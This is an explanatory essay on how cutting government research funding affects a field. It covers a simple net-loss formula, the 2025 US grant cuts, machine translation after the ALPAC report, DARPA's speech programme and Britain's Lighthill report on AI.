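# Withdrawing government research funding as a way to slow a field

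## How a funding cut can slow research, and how to tell whether it did

Governments fund a large part of university research, and sometimes they stop funding a particular line of it. Officials may have lost faith in the results, money may be short, or legislators may object to the work on moral or political grounds. The United States cut funding for machine translation research after 1966, and in 1993 it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator. Britain cut funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research after a critical report in 1973.

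Funding withdrawal is a government's decision to stop or sharply cut its own payments for a line of research while the research stays legal. A ban makes the research illegal no matter who pays for it, but after a funding withdrawal scientists may continue with money from a company, a charity, a state government or another country, if they can find any. In American budget law, Congress may authorise an activity without being obliged to fund it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016) explains, so a line of work can stay lawful and receive no federal money.

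Governments can withdraw research funding in several ways. An agency can end a programme by letting its grants run out and making no new ones. A legislature can leave an agency's budget alone but narrow what the agency may spend it on, as Congress did to the Defense Department with the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. Such limits often take the form of an appropriations rider, a clause in a yearly spending law that bars or caps spending on a named purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* counts riders among the main ways Congress controls agencies, and says they usually provide either that "none of the funds" may go to the purpose or that spending on it is "not to exceed" some sum. Yearly riders must be renewed each year, as Congress has done since the 1990s with the Dickey-Wicker rider on human embryo research. Cancelling a single large project, such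 as an accelerator, is the bluntest form of withdrawal, because researchers can't do even part of the planned work with a partly built machine.

### What a cut does to a field

Most research money pays for people and equipment, so a cut affects those first. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, reports that the federal government provided roughly 70% of university computer science funding from 1973 on. Federal agencies also paid for between 59% and 76% of computer science departments' research equipment each year from 1981 to 1995. Much of the federal money supported graduate students, and many research managers in industry told the Council that educated students were the most valuable product of university research for them. Cutting federal funding would therefore have left industry with fewer trained recruits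 several years later.

The American cuts of 2025 show the early stages in more detail than any older case. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) cites a count that the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants in the first months of that year, affecting about 3,800 projects. *Existential dread* (Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe, 2026) surveyed physicists at several career stages about how the changes had affected their work. More than half of each group called the effect negative or very negative. They described lost grants, trouble hiring, and supplies and equipment they could no longer afford. One associate professor had lost two awards, each with up to 18 months of funding left.

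The associate professors were the gloomiest group, even though each held a private foundation grant worth up to $1.3 million over five years. The grants evidently did not make up for the federal money the professors had lost or feared losing. But the survey measures perceptions, and its samples are unusual because the professors were all grantees of one foundation, and the students and postdoctoral researchers came from two conferences for women and gender minorities in physics.

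Some researchers leave when funding is cut. In March 2025, Azoulay and colleagues asked 916 young biomedical scientists how they felt then and how they had felt six months before. The share likely to stay in academia fell by 22 percentage points, and the share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21. Those figures measure intentions, but *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports actual departures. Among new physics PhDs without US citizenship, the proportion leaving the country rose from 16% to 29% in one year. The government had also tightened visa policy over the same months, and *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026) reports that both the funding cuts and the visa changes played a part. The proportion of US citizens leaving also rose, from 9% to about 12%, which suggests that visas were only part of the cause.

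Researchers can leave a country without leaving their field. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) describes a marine scientist who gave up a post in California and now does the same research in Helsinki. This is an example of displacement, in which research continues in another country, institution or discipline, or under another name. Her work is a loss to the United States but not to marine science. Anyone asking whether a cut slowed a field has to look for such people before counting them as losses.

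A funding cut can also hurt a field's reputation, and that effect is harder to trace. When a government announces that a field is not worth its money, students and other funders hear it too. A poor reputation can hold a field back even without a cut, as the history of geoengineering suggests. For years climate scientists avoided the subject of deliberately cooling the planet. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold, according to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

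### A rough way to count the loss

Whether any of this adds up to much depends first on how much of a field's money the government supplied and how much of the gap other funders filled. Money from companies, charities, states or other countries that takes the place of what the government withdrew is replacement funding. The share of a field's total money that is gone after counting it is the net loss. A simple accounting aid, which adds up money and predicts nothing about discoveries, is:

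net loss = s × c × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of the field's money that came from the withdrawn source, c is the fraction of that source the government cut, and r is the fraction of the missing money that others replaced.

Suppose a hypothetical field gets 80% of its money from the government. If the government withdraws all of it, and charities and companies replace a quarter of that amount, the field loses 0.8 × 1 × 0.75, or 60% of its money. A hypothetical field that gets 1% of its money from the government would lose only 1%, even if the government withdrew all of it and nobody replaced it. It could lose more only through the reputational route, in which the government's withdrawal scares private funders into leaving too, making r negative.

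Governments sometimes cut research funding because they expect r to be high. In 2004 the United States reduced the university computer science budget of DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, from $214 million to $123 million, partly because corporate funding was growing. Babina, He and colleagues cite that decision in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, which measures what usually happens after such cuts. They followed about 18,000 people paid from research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. Some 1,300 of them had relied mainly on federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. After the cut, these researchers' federal funding dropped by about 28%. Private funding rose by 29% in fields that got any, and total funding fell by 14%.

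Federal money made up about 80% of funding in the sample, so with no replacement, a 28% fall in federal money should have reduced these people's total funding by about 22%. Their total fell by 14%, which means other money replaced a little under 40% of the loss (r is a little under 0.4). This is only a rough guide to the size of r, because it combines averages from separate estimates.

The formula leaves out a good deal, including minimum scale. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) argues that a university department needs a critical number of active researchers just to hire and evaluate staff properly. A field that loses 60% of its money might keep 40% of its groups at full strength, or end up with many groups that are all too small to function.

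Timing also matters, because the effects of a cut can outlast it. In the programmes that Babina and colleagues studied, money returned to its old level in less than three years, but the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed down long afterwards. By then, students had moved to other projects and teams had found other sponsors. The number of grants can also fall when total spending barely changes. Spending by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, largely caught up by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, so c was close to zero when measured by total spending. But the agency made about 3,500 fewer grants than its yearly average over the previous decade, because it was paying for more multiyear grants up front.

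The effect of a cut also depends on how strongly output responds to money. If a field's output falls by half the percentage that its funding does, a 60% net loss of funding means about 30% fewer results. The measured response depends heavily on which results one counts. Babina and colleagues found that a 14% fall in total funding came with about 15% fewer publications, but 26% fewer in basic research, which aims at understanding and need not have a specific application. The chance that a researcher would appear as an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be narrow and little cited, and companies owned more of them. Babina and colleagues attribute much of this to the switch from government to private funding, since private sponsors write contracts that give them rights over the results. A cut can therefore redirect a field while barely changing how active it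 appears, and r alone is not enough to detect that.

### Four measures and a missing comparison

Historians of these episodes mostly have four kinds of evidence: spending, papers, people, and the date of some milestone, such as the first system that worked well enough to sell. Each can mislead. Spending records tend to cover the funder that withdrew better than the ones that replaced it. Paper counts drop when researchers rename their subject. Headcounts give a field's leading figure the same weight as a first-year student. A milestone date is closest to what people usually mean by "slowed", but something other than funding may have delayed that one event. The National Research Council gives the example of computer graphics, where advances had little wide effect until suitable hardware became common. It also warns that the lag between research and product often runs to decades, which gives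 other causes plenty of time to affect the date.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened to the field without the cut. A government that gives up on a field has often noticed something wrong with it. If the field was already failing, it would have lost researchers and produced fewer papers anyway, and the cut may have been a symptom of the decline. Companies can also lose confidence in a field when no government has withdrawn a grant. The National Research Council recounts that IBM and AT&T set up small AI programmes in the 1950s, then scaled them back towards practical topics once it became clear that fundamental work might not pay off for more than a decade. When public and private money leave together, this may be stronger evidence about the prospects of the research than about the power of either funder.

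A field may lose funding because it was already declining, and Babina and colleagues address this problem about as well as anyone has. They compared 61 programmes that suffered one large cut with 210 that never did. Funding in the cut programmes showed no consistent decline beforehand and recovered afterwards, which would be unlikely if the fields had run out of promising work. They also found no immediate drop among private companies working in the matching technologies, as one would expect if the science was still healthy. But the study covers only temporary cuts, its publication data are limited to biomedicine, and its yearly figures for total publications are noisy.

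Another approach is to simulate a cut using past grants. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes how he and three other economists took NIH awards from 1980 to 2007 and used the original peer review scores to identify the 40% of grants that a smaller agency would presumably have refused. They then looked for links from those grants to later medicines. More than half of the drugs approved in the United States since 2000 are linked to research that would probably have lost its funding, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life changing medicines*. But a link doesn't show that a drug depended on the grant, so the study can't show how many drugs would have been lost. Some of the research would have found another sponsor, and some of the drugs would have been developed by another route, arrived a few years later, or never arrived.

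Nobody can run either analysis on a single decision taken in 1966 or 1973. The best available substitutes for these historical cases are the field's trend before the cut, the same field in a country that kept funding it, and the later record of the ideas that the critics dismissed.

### Why people who study slowing AI collect such cases

Much of the recent interest in these episodes comes from people who think advanced AI could be dangerous and want to know whether anyone can slow a technology down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complains that her colleagues treat the idea as radical and unheard of. She thinks societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. She would count a decline in general funding for AI, among other things, as slowing it.

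AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which an actor had reason to expect substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor, such as ethical objections or risks to other people. The group has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its main doubt about its cases is whether anyone in particular was really tempted, since much of the benefit would have gone to the public. The project's running list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, mentions AI winters, the periods when funding for and interest in AI fell, but keeps them separate from the resisted temptations and marks them as not yet investigated. That separation seems right, since a funder that withdraws because it expects no results has not resisted a temptation.

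Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) covers a wider range of cases, listing technologies that states or companies delayed or abandoned for any reason, including cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments and public pressure. The list includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and Strategic Computing, DARPA's ten-year effort to build thinking machines. Maas thinks such surveys probably undercount, because people largely forget weapons that were never built. He also describes another part of the counterfactual problem, that observers tend to conclude a technology could never have worked after a state drops it. He is cautious about applying these cases to AI, because restraint came more easily where a technology had one strong institutional owner and no profitable uses along the way, and he finds both conditions weak or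 absent in AI.

*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) suggests choosing comparisons by who was developing the technology and why anyone wanted to restrain it. Funding withdrawals are awkward comparisons on the second point because few of the governments that cut the fields examined here meant to prevent a danger. Most were disappointed, short of money or doubtful that the work served the agency paying for it. Embryo research comes nearest to the AI Impacts criterion, because its opponents in Congress objected to the work itself and were willing to forgo any medical treatments it might produce. The other cases are evidence of what happens to a field when it loses public money, but they offer much less evidence on whether a government would give up a technology it expected to work.

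## Machine translation after 1966 and speech recognition after 1976

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate text between human languages, was one of the first fields in computing to lose its government funding. That funding had started largely because of a demonstration in January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating 49 Russian sentences into English. The organisers had picked the sentences carefully, and the program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins (2001) writes in *Machine translation over fifty years* that the demonstration had little scientific value but was impressive enough to start large-scale American funding.

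The money came from the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which wanted to read Soviet science. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report that led to the cut, put their spending over about a decade at $19.8 million: $11.9 million from Defense, $6.6 million from NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Later writers often repeat $20 million, but Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks American machine translation research got closer to $12-13 million. The larger total includes grants to a British group and to a linguistics project in Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation. He also suspects that up to two thirds of the Air Force's grants went to computer equipment.

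*Machine Translation* (Locke, 1975) summarises a 1960 survey that found 14 American groups with about 150 people and $1.5 million a year, 10 Soviet groups with about 300 people and a similar budget, and only a handful of groups elsewhere. On those figures, even a complete American withdrawal with no replacement funding would have removed only about half of the world's money for machine translation.

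### What the committee compared

By 1963 or 1964 the sponsors had begun to doubt that they were getting much for their money. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964. John Pierce, a communications engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired it. Two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

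ALPAC compared machine translation with paying people to translate. In one study it used, readers received Russian scientific papers as human translations, raw machine output, or postedited output, which a person had corrected. In physics, people reading the raw output were 21% slower than those reading the human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Postediting narrowed the gaps to 11% and 13% but used up most of the savings. The Air Force's postedited system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 for outside contractors, and took an average of 109 days to deliver a document. A government translation service promised 50 pages in 15 days. The service had 4,000 translators under contract but used only about 300 in an average month, so ALPAC saw no shortage for machines to relieve. It found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

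Some of the committee's comparisons were unfair. It printed samples from four current systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the 1954 sentences read better. But Hutchins points out that IBM and Georgetown had built the 1954 program for exactly those sentences, while the newer systems had to translate ordinary scientific prose, and two of them were still prototypes. He also faults the committee for considering only the American government's need to read Russian and ignoring the needs of commerce and industry. An Air Force critic whom Locke quotes accused it of using obsolete figures and leaving out dissenting experts. Still, Hutchins accepts the central finding that the quality was poor and did not justify the money.

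The committee's first recommendation, which Hutchins's summary leaves out, was that the government support computational linguistics (the study of language with computers) as a science, including experiments in translation. The second was to pay for practical help to human translators, such as computer-made glossaries and faster publishing. Another Academy committee feared that officials would take the report as a reason to stop funding both computational linguistics and machine translation, so it later asked Pierce for a statement. In it he suggested $2.5-3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres, more than the roughly $2 million a year that the agencies had been spending on machine translation.

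### Who carried on translating

Funding was already unsteady before the ALPAC report. The report's tables show that the Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $1.5 million in 1959, $0.6 million in 1963, $2 million in 1964 and $0.7 million in 1965. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, Georgetown's funding stopped after 1963, and the projects at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ended in 1964 and 1965. The field had therefore lost several of its best-known groups before the report, and some of the later decline would probably have happened without it.

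The decline that followed was nonetheless much steeper. Locke reports that government support disappeared except for the Air Force's, and Troike (1976) likewise describes its "virtual elimination" in *The Future of MT*. Wayne State University kept a project going until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. IBM, the RAND Corporation and the electronics company Bunker-Ramo continued, but with gradually shrinking support.

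American companies did little to replace the lost money, perhaps because the report had damaged the field's reputation. For years afterwards, an interest in machine translation was "something to keep quiet about", in Hutchins's words, and in 1968 the field's professional association dropped machine translation from its name. Companies could also have seen the poor output for themselves and reached the committee's conclusion independently. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, points to the field's dependence on a few military sponsors, which left it vulnerable when they changed their minds.

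People kept using machine translation while research was scarce. Government agencies had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly, according to Slocum (1984), and private companies kept selling systems based on the mid-1960s technology that the committee had condemned. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, developed Systran, which the Air Force installed in 1970 and the European Communities bought in 1976. Troike reports that scientists at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, and at Euratom, the European atomic agency, preferred machine translation to human translators when they had a choice.

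Much of the research continued abroad without the Americans. Canada's bilingual policy created more English-French translation work than its translators could handle, and a Montreal group that started in 1970 built Météo, which began translating weather forecasts in 1976. A French group in Grenoble had been working since 1960, and a German one started in Saarbrücken in 1967. Soviet researchers argued that the lack of practical results was a reason to put more effort into the field. In the 1980s Japan's large computer companies were the most active commercially. The German company Siemens revived the American project in Texas in 1978 by sponsoring it, and the project later became a commercial German-English system.

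Accounts differ on how much the American decision discouraged other governments. Hutchins (1990), in *Out of the Shadows*, thinks the report influenced funding throughout the world, whereas Locke found that several countries reviewed their programmes and mostly kept them. The list of groups active abroad in the 1970s fits Locke's account better.

### Five years of speech research

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started a speech recognition programme called Speech Understanding Research. He did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also chaired the committee on machine translation. By Roberts's account, Pierce said that nobody could make a computer understand human speech. In 1969 Pierce had published a letter attacking the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought otherwise.

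Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow that with a second five-year program, the National Research Council reports. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, SRI in California, the System Development Corporation, and the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman.

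At the end of the first five years, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one called HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean". Nobody tested the system that SRI and the System Development Corporation had built. HARPY came closest to the targets and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed at the outset exactly how to test the systems, and they now disagreed over whether the tests had been fair. Some people, including managers inside DARPA, concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA refused to fund the second five years.

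Other motives may have played a part. After the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, some members of Congress were asking what AI research, including speech research, did for defence. J.C.R. Licklider, a former head of the same DARPA office who had advised the programme, later said that it had met its main objectives but had not produced a device striking enough to save it. He also recalled a feeling that speech understanding was "a bit ahead of its time".

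### From IBM's speech laboratory back to translation

IBM was already working on speech recognition and continued. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, explains that its interest was commercial, because smaller computers were taking customers from its mainframes and speech recognition needed a lot of computing power. Most of DARPA's researchers had tried to give their programs knowledge of grammar and of what the speaker was likely to be talking about, but Fred Jelinek's group at IBM relied on statistics instead.

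The method uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the words as a hidden sequence that produces the sounds on the recording. In simplified form, the program looks for the sequence of words W that gives the highest value of

P(W) × P(S | W)

where S is the recorded sound. P(W) is the probability of that sequence of words in English, which researchers estimate by counting how often words follow one another in a large body of text. P(S | W) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds. Nobody has to write a rule of grammar, but the counting takes a lot of text, which was hard to find in electronic form in the 1970s. IBM found much of it in 100 million words of legal documents that it had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, although a mainframe needed all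 night to process a sentence.

James and Janet Baker, doctoral students at Carnegie Mellon during the DARPA programme, also pioneered the use of hidden Markov models for continuous speech. Their program, DRAGON, was the predecessor of HARPY. When they graduated in 1975 they joined IBM, one of the few organisations still working on continuous speech with a large vocabulary. Frustrated by IBM's reluctance to sell simpler products, they left in 1979 for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. Exxon left the speech business less than three years later, and in 1982 the Bakers founded their own company, Dragon Systems.

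DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984 as part of its Strategic Computing programme, supporting many of the same institutions as before. Dragon won the first of a series of DARPA contracts in 1986. To avoid another quarrel over testing, the agency and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance and ran the tests every year. The National Research Council credits these evaluations with quickly spreading the most successful techniques, but says they may have narrowed the range of approaches researchers tried. In 1997 Dragon launched a program for personal computers that took dictation in continuous speech, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. IBM released its own within weeks, and the two companies together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year.

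In the late 1980s IBM also brought the statistical method back to translation. If S in the formula stands for a French sentence and W for a possible English version, the same calculation finds a likely translation. The second probability has to come from texts that exist in both languages, and IBM used the debates of the Canadian parliament. Its system, Candide, had virtually no linguistic rules. Hutchins writes that almost half of the phrases it translated either matched the official version or were acceptable alternatives, and that this surprised most researchers in the field.

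### Lost years or a cleared path?

On one reading, the cuts delayed both fields by years. The best evidence for translation comes from Troike, who wrote in 1976 that the working systems rested on research nearly twenty years old. He thought that advances in computing and linguistics had since made much better translation possible. A Berkeley project had tried to use these advances, but it was cut back in 1975 for lack of funds. Hutchins adds that American work on languages other than English suffered while Europe and Japan made progress, and that government circles took two decades to begin to correct this.

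Countries that kept funding machine translation provide a comparison that is usually missing, and their results suggest that the loss from the American cuts was modest. Their researchers mostly wrote more elaborate linguistic rules. Grenoble's influential Ariane system never went into regular operation, and the European Communities' large Eurotra project finished at the end of the 1980s with no working system in prospect. Continued American funding would probably have produced similar results. It might also have produced a few narrow but useful systems like Météo, and America would have kept more of its specialists. But it seems unlikely to have brought good general translation forward by twenty years.

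The other reading is that the cuts helped the fields by clearing away methods that didn't work. Troike himself called the reduction "timely", because the existing programmes had already done most of what the computers and linguistics of the day allowed. IBM's success also came from a corporate laboratory that did not classify its speech work as AI.

The dates fit this reading poorly, however. The Bakers developed their statistical program with DARPA money before the cut, and IBM took up speech for commercial reasons, not because DARPA had left a gap. Statistical work on translation also existed before 1966. RAND had analysed a large collection of Russian physics texts in this way, so the government withdrew funding from an early version of the better approach along with the rest. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in much of language processing. DARPA had by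 then been funding research again for eight years, and its yearly tests probably did more to discredit the weaker methods than the lack of money had.

The cut in speech funding probably delayed the first good product very little, because computers were too slow. The Bakers' 1,000-word system at IBM took about an hour to decode one sentence on a mainframe. They did not expect desktop machines to handle continuous speech until late 1993, when they began preparing the product they launched in 1997. Another five years of DARPA funding could have trained more students and tested more ideas in the late 1970s, but it would not have made desktop computers faster. Pierce was still wrong to dismiss speech recognition entirely, but his committee's more cautious forecast about translation held up for over two decades.

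The field was lucky to find replacement funding, though. Between 1976 and 1984, large-vocabulary speech research in America depended heavily on IBM's hope of selling more mainframes, and Exxon's exit shows how quickly a company could lose interest.

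## The Lighthill report and British artificial intelligence

An American committee had judged machine translation, but for artificial intelligence British officials relied on one mathematician, Sir James Lighthill, who spent two months on the subject. Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council, wrote to him in September 1971 about reviewing the field and warned him of "plausible charlatans". The council was the main funder of university science in Britain, so a group that lost its support had few other places to apply.

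Much of the money at stake went to the University of Edinburgh, where Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker, had started a small research group in 1963. Edinburgh soon became one of the few places in the world working on AI, along with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, according to *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024). In 1966 a large council grant paid for a new department, which Michie ran with two scientists from Cambridge, the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins. Michie wanted to learn how to design intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted to use computers to find out how the mind works.

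Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, describes friction among the Edinburgh researchers over who should do the administration and who got time on the computers. Gregory left for Bristol in 1970 with money from the Medical Research Council, and the university split the department into separate units under a steering committee. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, writes that the Science Research Council knew about the discord and responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Howe had taken over Gregory's group and later led the university's AI department for almost twenty years. Money was also a worry, because Edinburgh and Sussex, the other main centre, were both pressing for expensive American computers.

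Part of the council wanted to spend more on AI. In June 1972 the council published a review by its computing committee, which listed machine intelligence among the long-range topics that deserved more support. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, complains that Flowers commissioned Lighthill's report on a personal basis, and that it displaced the official review without going to the full council. Michie was not neutral, since his laboratory lost the most, but Lighthill's introduction confirms that the chairman decided to commission the report.

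### Automation, the nervous system and the bridge

Lighthill was famous for his work on fluid dynamics and claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. He read the literature, talked or wrote to about 50 people, including most of the leading researchers, and finished the report in July 1972. He called it a "highly personal view". Michie recalls that when Lighthill visited Edinburgh, he asked to see the laboratory's robot but did not want anyone to operate it or explain it to him.

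The *Lighthill Report*, which Chilton Computing has published online, divides the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, is work intended to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading handwriting, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C is the use of computers to study the central nervous system, for example by comparing the behaviour of a model of part of the brain with experimental data. Lighthill thought that both had clear aims and had made respectable progress, although often less than people had hoped. He put speech recognition and machine translation in category A and saw great economic incentives for them, but called their progress very disappointing.

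The B in category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill used "robot" to mean a device that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job. Edinburgh's FREDDY fitted that description. Its second version could use vision to find the parts of a toy wooden model in a heap, then put the model together. The task had no practical use, but it forced the builders to make vision, planning and movement work together. Researchers hoped that such work would produce ideas for both factory automation and psychology.

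Lighthill thought automation had more in common with control engineering, and nervous-system research with biology, than they had with each other. Without a bridge between them, the council could fund them as separate subjects, and universities could put them in separate departments. AI therefore made sense as a single field only if the bridge research connected them in a valuable way, and Lighthill thought it had done very little of that. He concluded that the bridge research had failed and expected it to lose its funding.

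His main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program plans by trying every possible sequence of actions. If it can choose among b actions at each step and the plan has d steps, it must examine

b^d

sequences. With ten possible actions, a plan of three steps means 1,000 sequences, while a plan of ten steps means 10 billion. A program could therefore do well on a toy problem and grind to a halt on a real one. Programmers could reduce the search by giving the program detailed human knowledge of the subject, but Lighthill counted the need for this as another disappointment.

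Some of Lighthill's arguments were much weaker. He speculated that men built robots to compensate for being unable to give birth, an idea he said he had reached "tentatively but perhaps quite wrongly".

### Which objections held up

The council published the report in 1973 with comments by Michie, Longuet-Higgins, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham. That June, at the Royal Institution in London, the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, Gregory and John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory.

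The best objection was that Lighthill had left out AI's own subject. McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, argued that the field's main scientific task was to study problem solving itself, whether the solver was a person, an animal or a machine. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Sutherland made a similar point by suggesting that the B in Lighthill's classification should stand for "basic". Lighthill had judged this research only by its contribution to neighbouring fields, a test that many established sciences would also have failed in their early years.

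But having a real question does not entitle a field to any particular amount of money, and McCarthy admitted that AI research had been "only moderately successful". He thought too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone had learned from it. He also wished that people who invented general schemes for intelligence would make more guarded predictions.

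McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They had, but they hadn't solved it, and Lighthill was right that the difficulty was fundamental. According to Communications of the ACM, when researchers later applied the mathematics of computational complexity to their problems, most of the important ones turned out to be "NP-complete (or worse)", which meant in practice that nobody knew a method that would solve every case quickly.

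Lighthill was wrong, however, to be disappointed that programs relied on human knowledge. McCarthy answered that finding ways to represent knowledge in a program was one of the central problems of AI, and that researchers needed to make progress on it before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves. By the late 1970s, expert systems, whose selling point was that they stored the knowledge of human specialists, had created new commercial interest in the field.

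Both sides of the debate misjudged computer chess. Lighthill complained that programs played only as well as an experienced amateur. McCarthy had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and he lost. He also expected master-level play to require programs to recognise patterns as people do, but they reached that level mainly by searching more positions.

Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill against his own colleagues. He had always regarded AI as a tool for understanding the brain, and in his reply he coined the term "cognitive science" for that kind of work. Cognitive science later became a discipline, which supports his view that AI was valuable for studying the brain but not the view that it had no other purpose.

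Michie defended Edinburgh's work and asked for more money, especially for better computers. He was right about the computers. Edinburgh had wanted a DEC-10, the machine most American AI researchers used, and wrote some of its most influential software of the 1970s for it.

Needham's reply contained the most practical advice. He disliked the label "artificial intelligence" because he thought it covered activities too varied for the council to have a single policy for or against them. If the council had followed this advice, it would have judged the Edinburgh projects one at a time, and it could have refused Michie's grants without discrediting a whole category of research.

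### What Britain cut

The council went on funding automation and nervous-system research separately, but left the "bridge" research between them without dedicated funding. According to Michie, FREDDY lost its funding in February 1973, two months before the report appeared in print, because officials had been circulating the report since the previous year. Some of the work evidently continued, since Williams and colleagues date the second FREDDY to 1973–76.

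The university reorganised AI again in 1974, after an internal review. It merged most of the units into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in a small research unit of his own, which left him isolated. Longuet-Higgins moved to Sussex and continued his research there. The Royal Society had been paying for his professorship since 1968, so his post did not depend on the council. The reorganisation was a response to the feud as well as to the report, since the senior staff had kept quarrelling under the earlier structure. Some of the disruption after 1973 would probably have happened whatever Lighthill had written.

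By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff. That figure is the best available evidence of how small AI had become at Edinburgh, but it overstates the fall. Two well-known members, Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, moved that year to the university's computer science department. The department also had researchers who were not on the academic staff, and a 1979 paper about one of its programs has five authors.

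Neither Howe nor Williams and colleagues give a staff total for 1973 or grant totals for any year, so the net loss cannot be calculated from their histories. The council's share of the field's money was clearly large, and little replacement funding is visible apart from the university's own. Before 1974 the Edinburgh units had taught only postgraduates. The new department began teaching undergraduates in 1974, added an introductory course in 1978 and launched a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. Teaching gave the university its own reason to keep AI staff, which probably helped the department survive.

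The loss of people is better documented than the loss of money, although the main source is Michie. He writes that most of the researchers who lost their posts found new ones overseas, and that the most gifted were the most likely to leave because other countries wanted them. Before the cut, his department had listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for 1968 to 1973. A group that productive would have attracted foreign universities, and its members' later work abroad counts as displacement.

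Edinburgh and Sussex had been the main British centres of AI research before the report, and both survived it. Smaller groups elsewhere may well have closed, but most of the work had been at these two, so the common claim that support ended at nearly all British universities makes the loss sound larger than it was. The online article *AI winter* describes the "complete dismantling of AI research in England" and then adds that research continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. The two statements are hard to reconcile, since Essex and Sussex are in England.

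The researchers who remained did some of their best work while funding was scarce. David Warren and his colleagues wrote a version of the programming language Prolog for the DEC-10, which Williams and colleagues credit with opening the way to Prolog's widespread use. In Prolog a programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Alan Bundy's group used the language to build MECHO, a program that solved school mechanics problems written in English. In 1977 Geoffrey Hinton, later a leading figure in neural networks, completed an Edinburgh thesis on vision under Longuet-Higgins.

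All this work fitted somewhere in Lighthill's categories. Theorem proving came under automation, and models of vision under the study of the nervous system. Researchers whose projects were close to an established field could keep going, while those who built robots to investigate intelligence in general had no obvious place to apply for funding.

### One laboratory or a whole field?

Historians disagree about what the report was for. In Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh writes that Flowers's council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Flowers's remark about charlatans and Howe's statement that the council was reacting to the feud both fit this reading. Bushell, citing the historian Jon Agar, adds that Lighthill received "quite a strong steer" about what the council expected him to find.

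Agar also suggests that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. If so, he would have disliked FREDDY whoever had asked for his opinion. This reading explains why he attacked robots that did no useful job and found more to like in industrial automation. It explains less well why he approved of nervous-system research, which he praised as the pursuit of knowledge "for its own sake".

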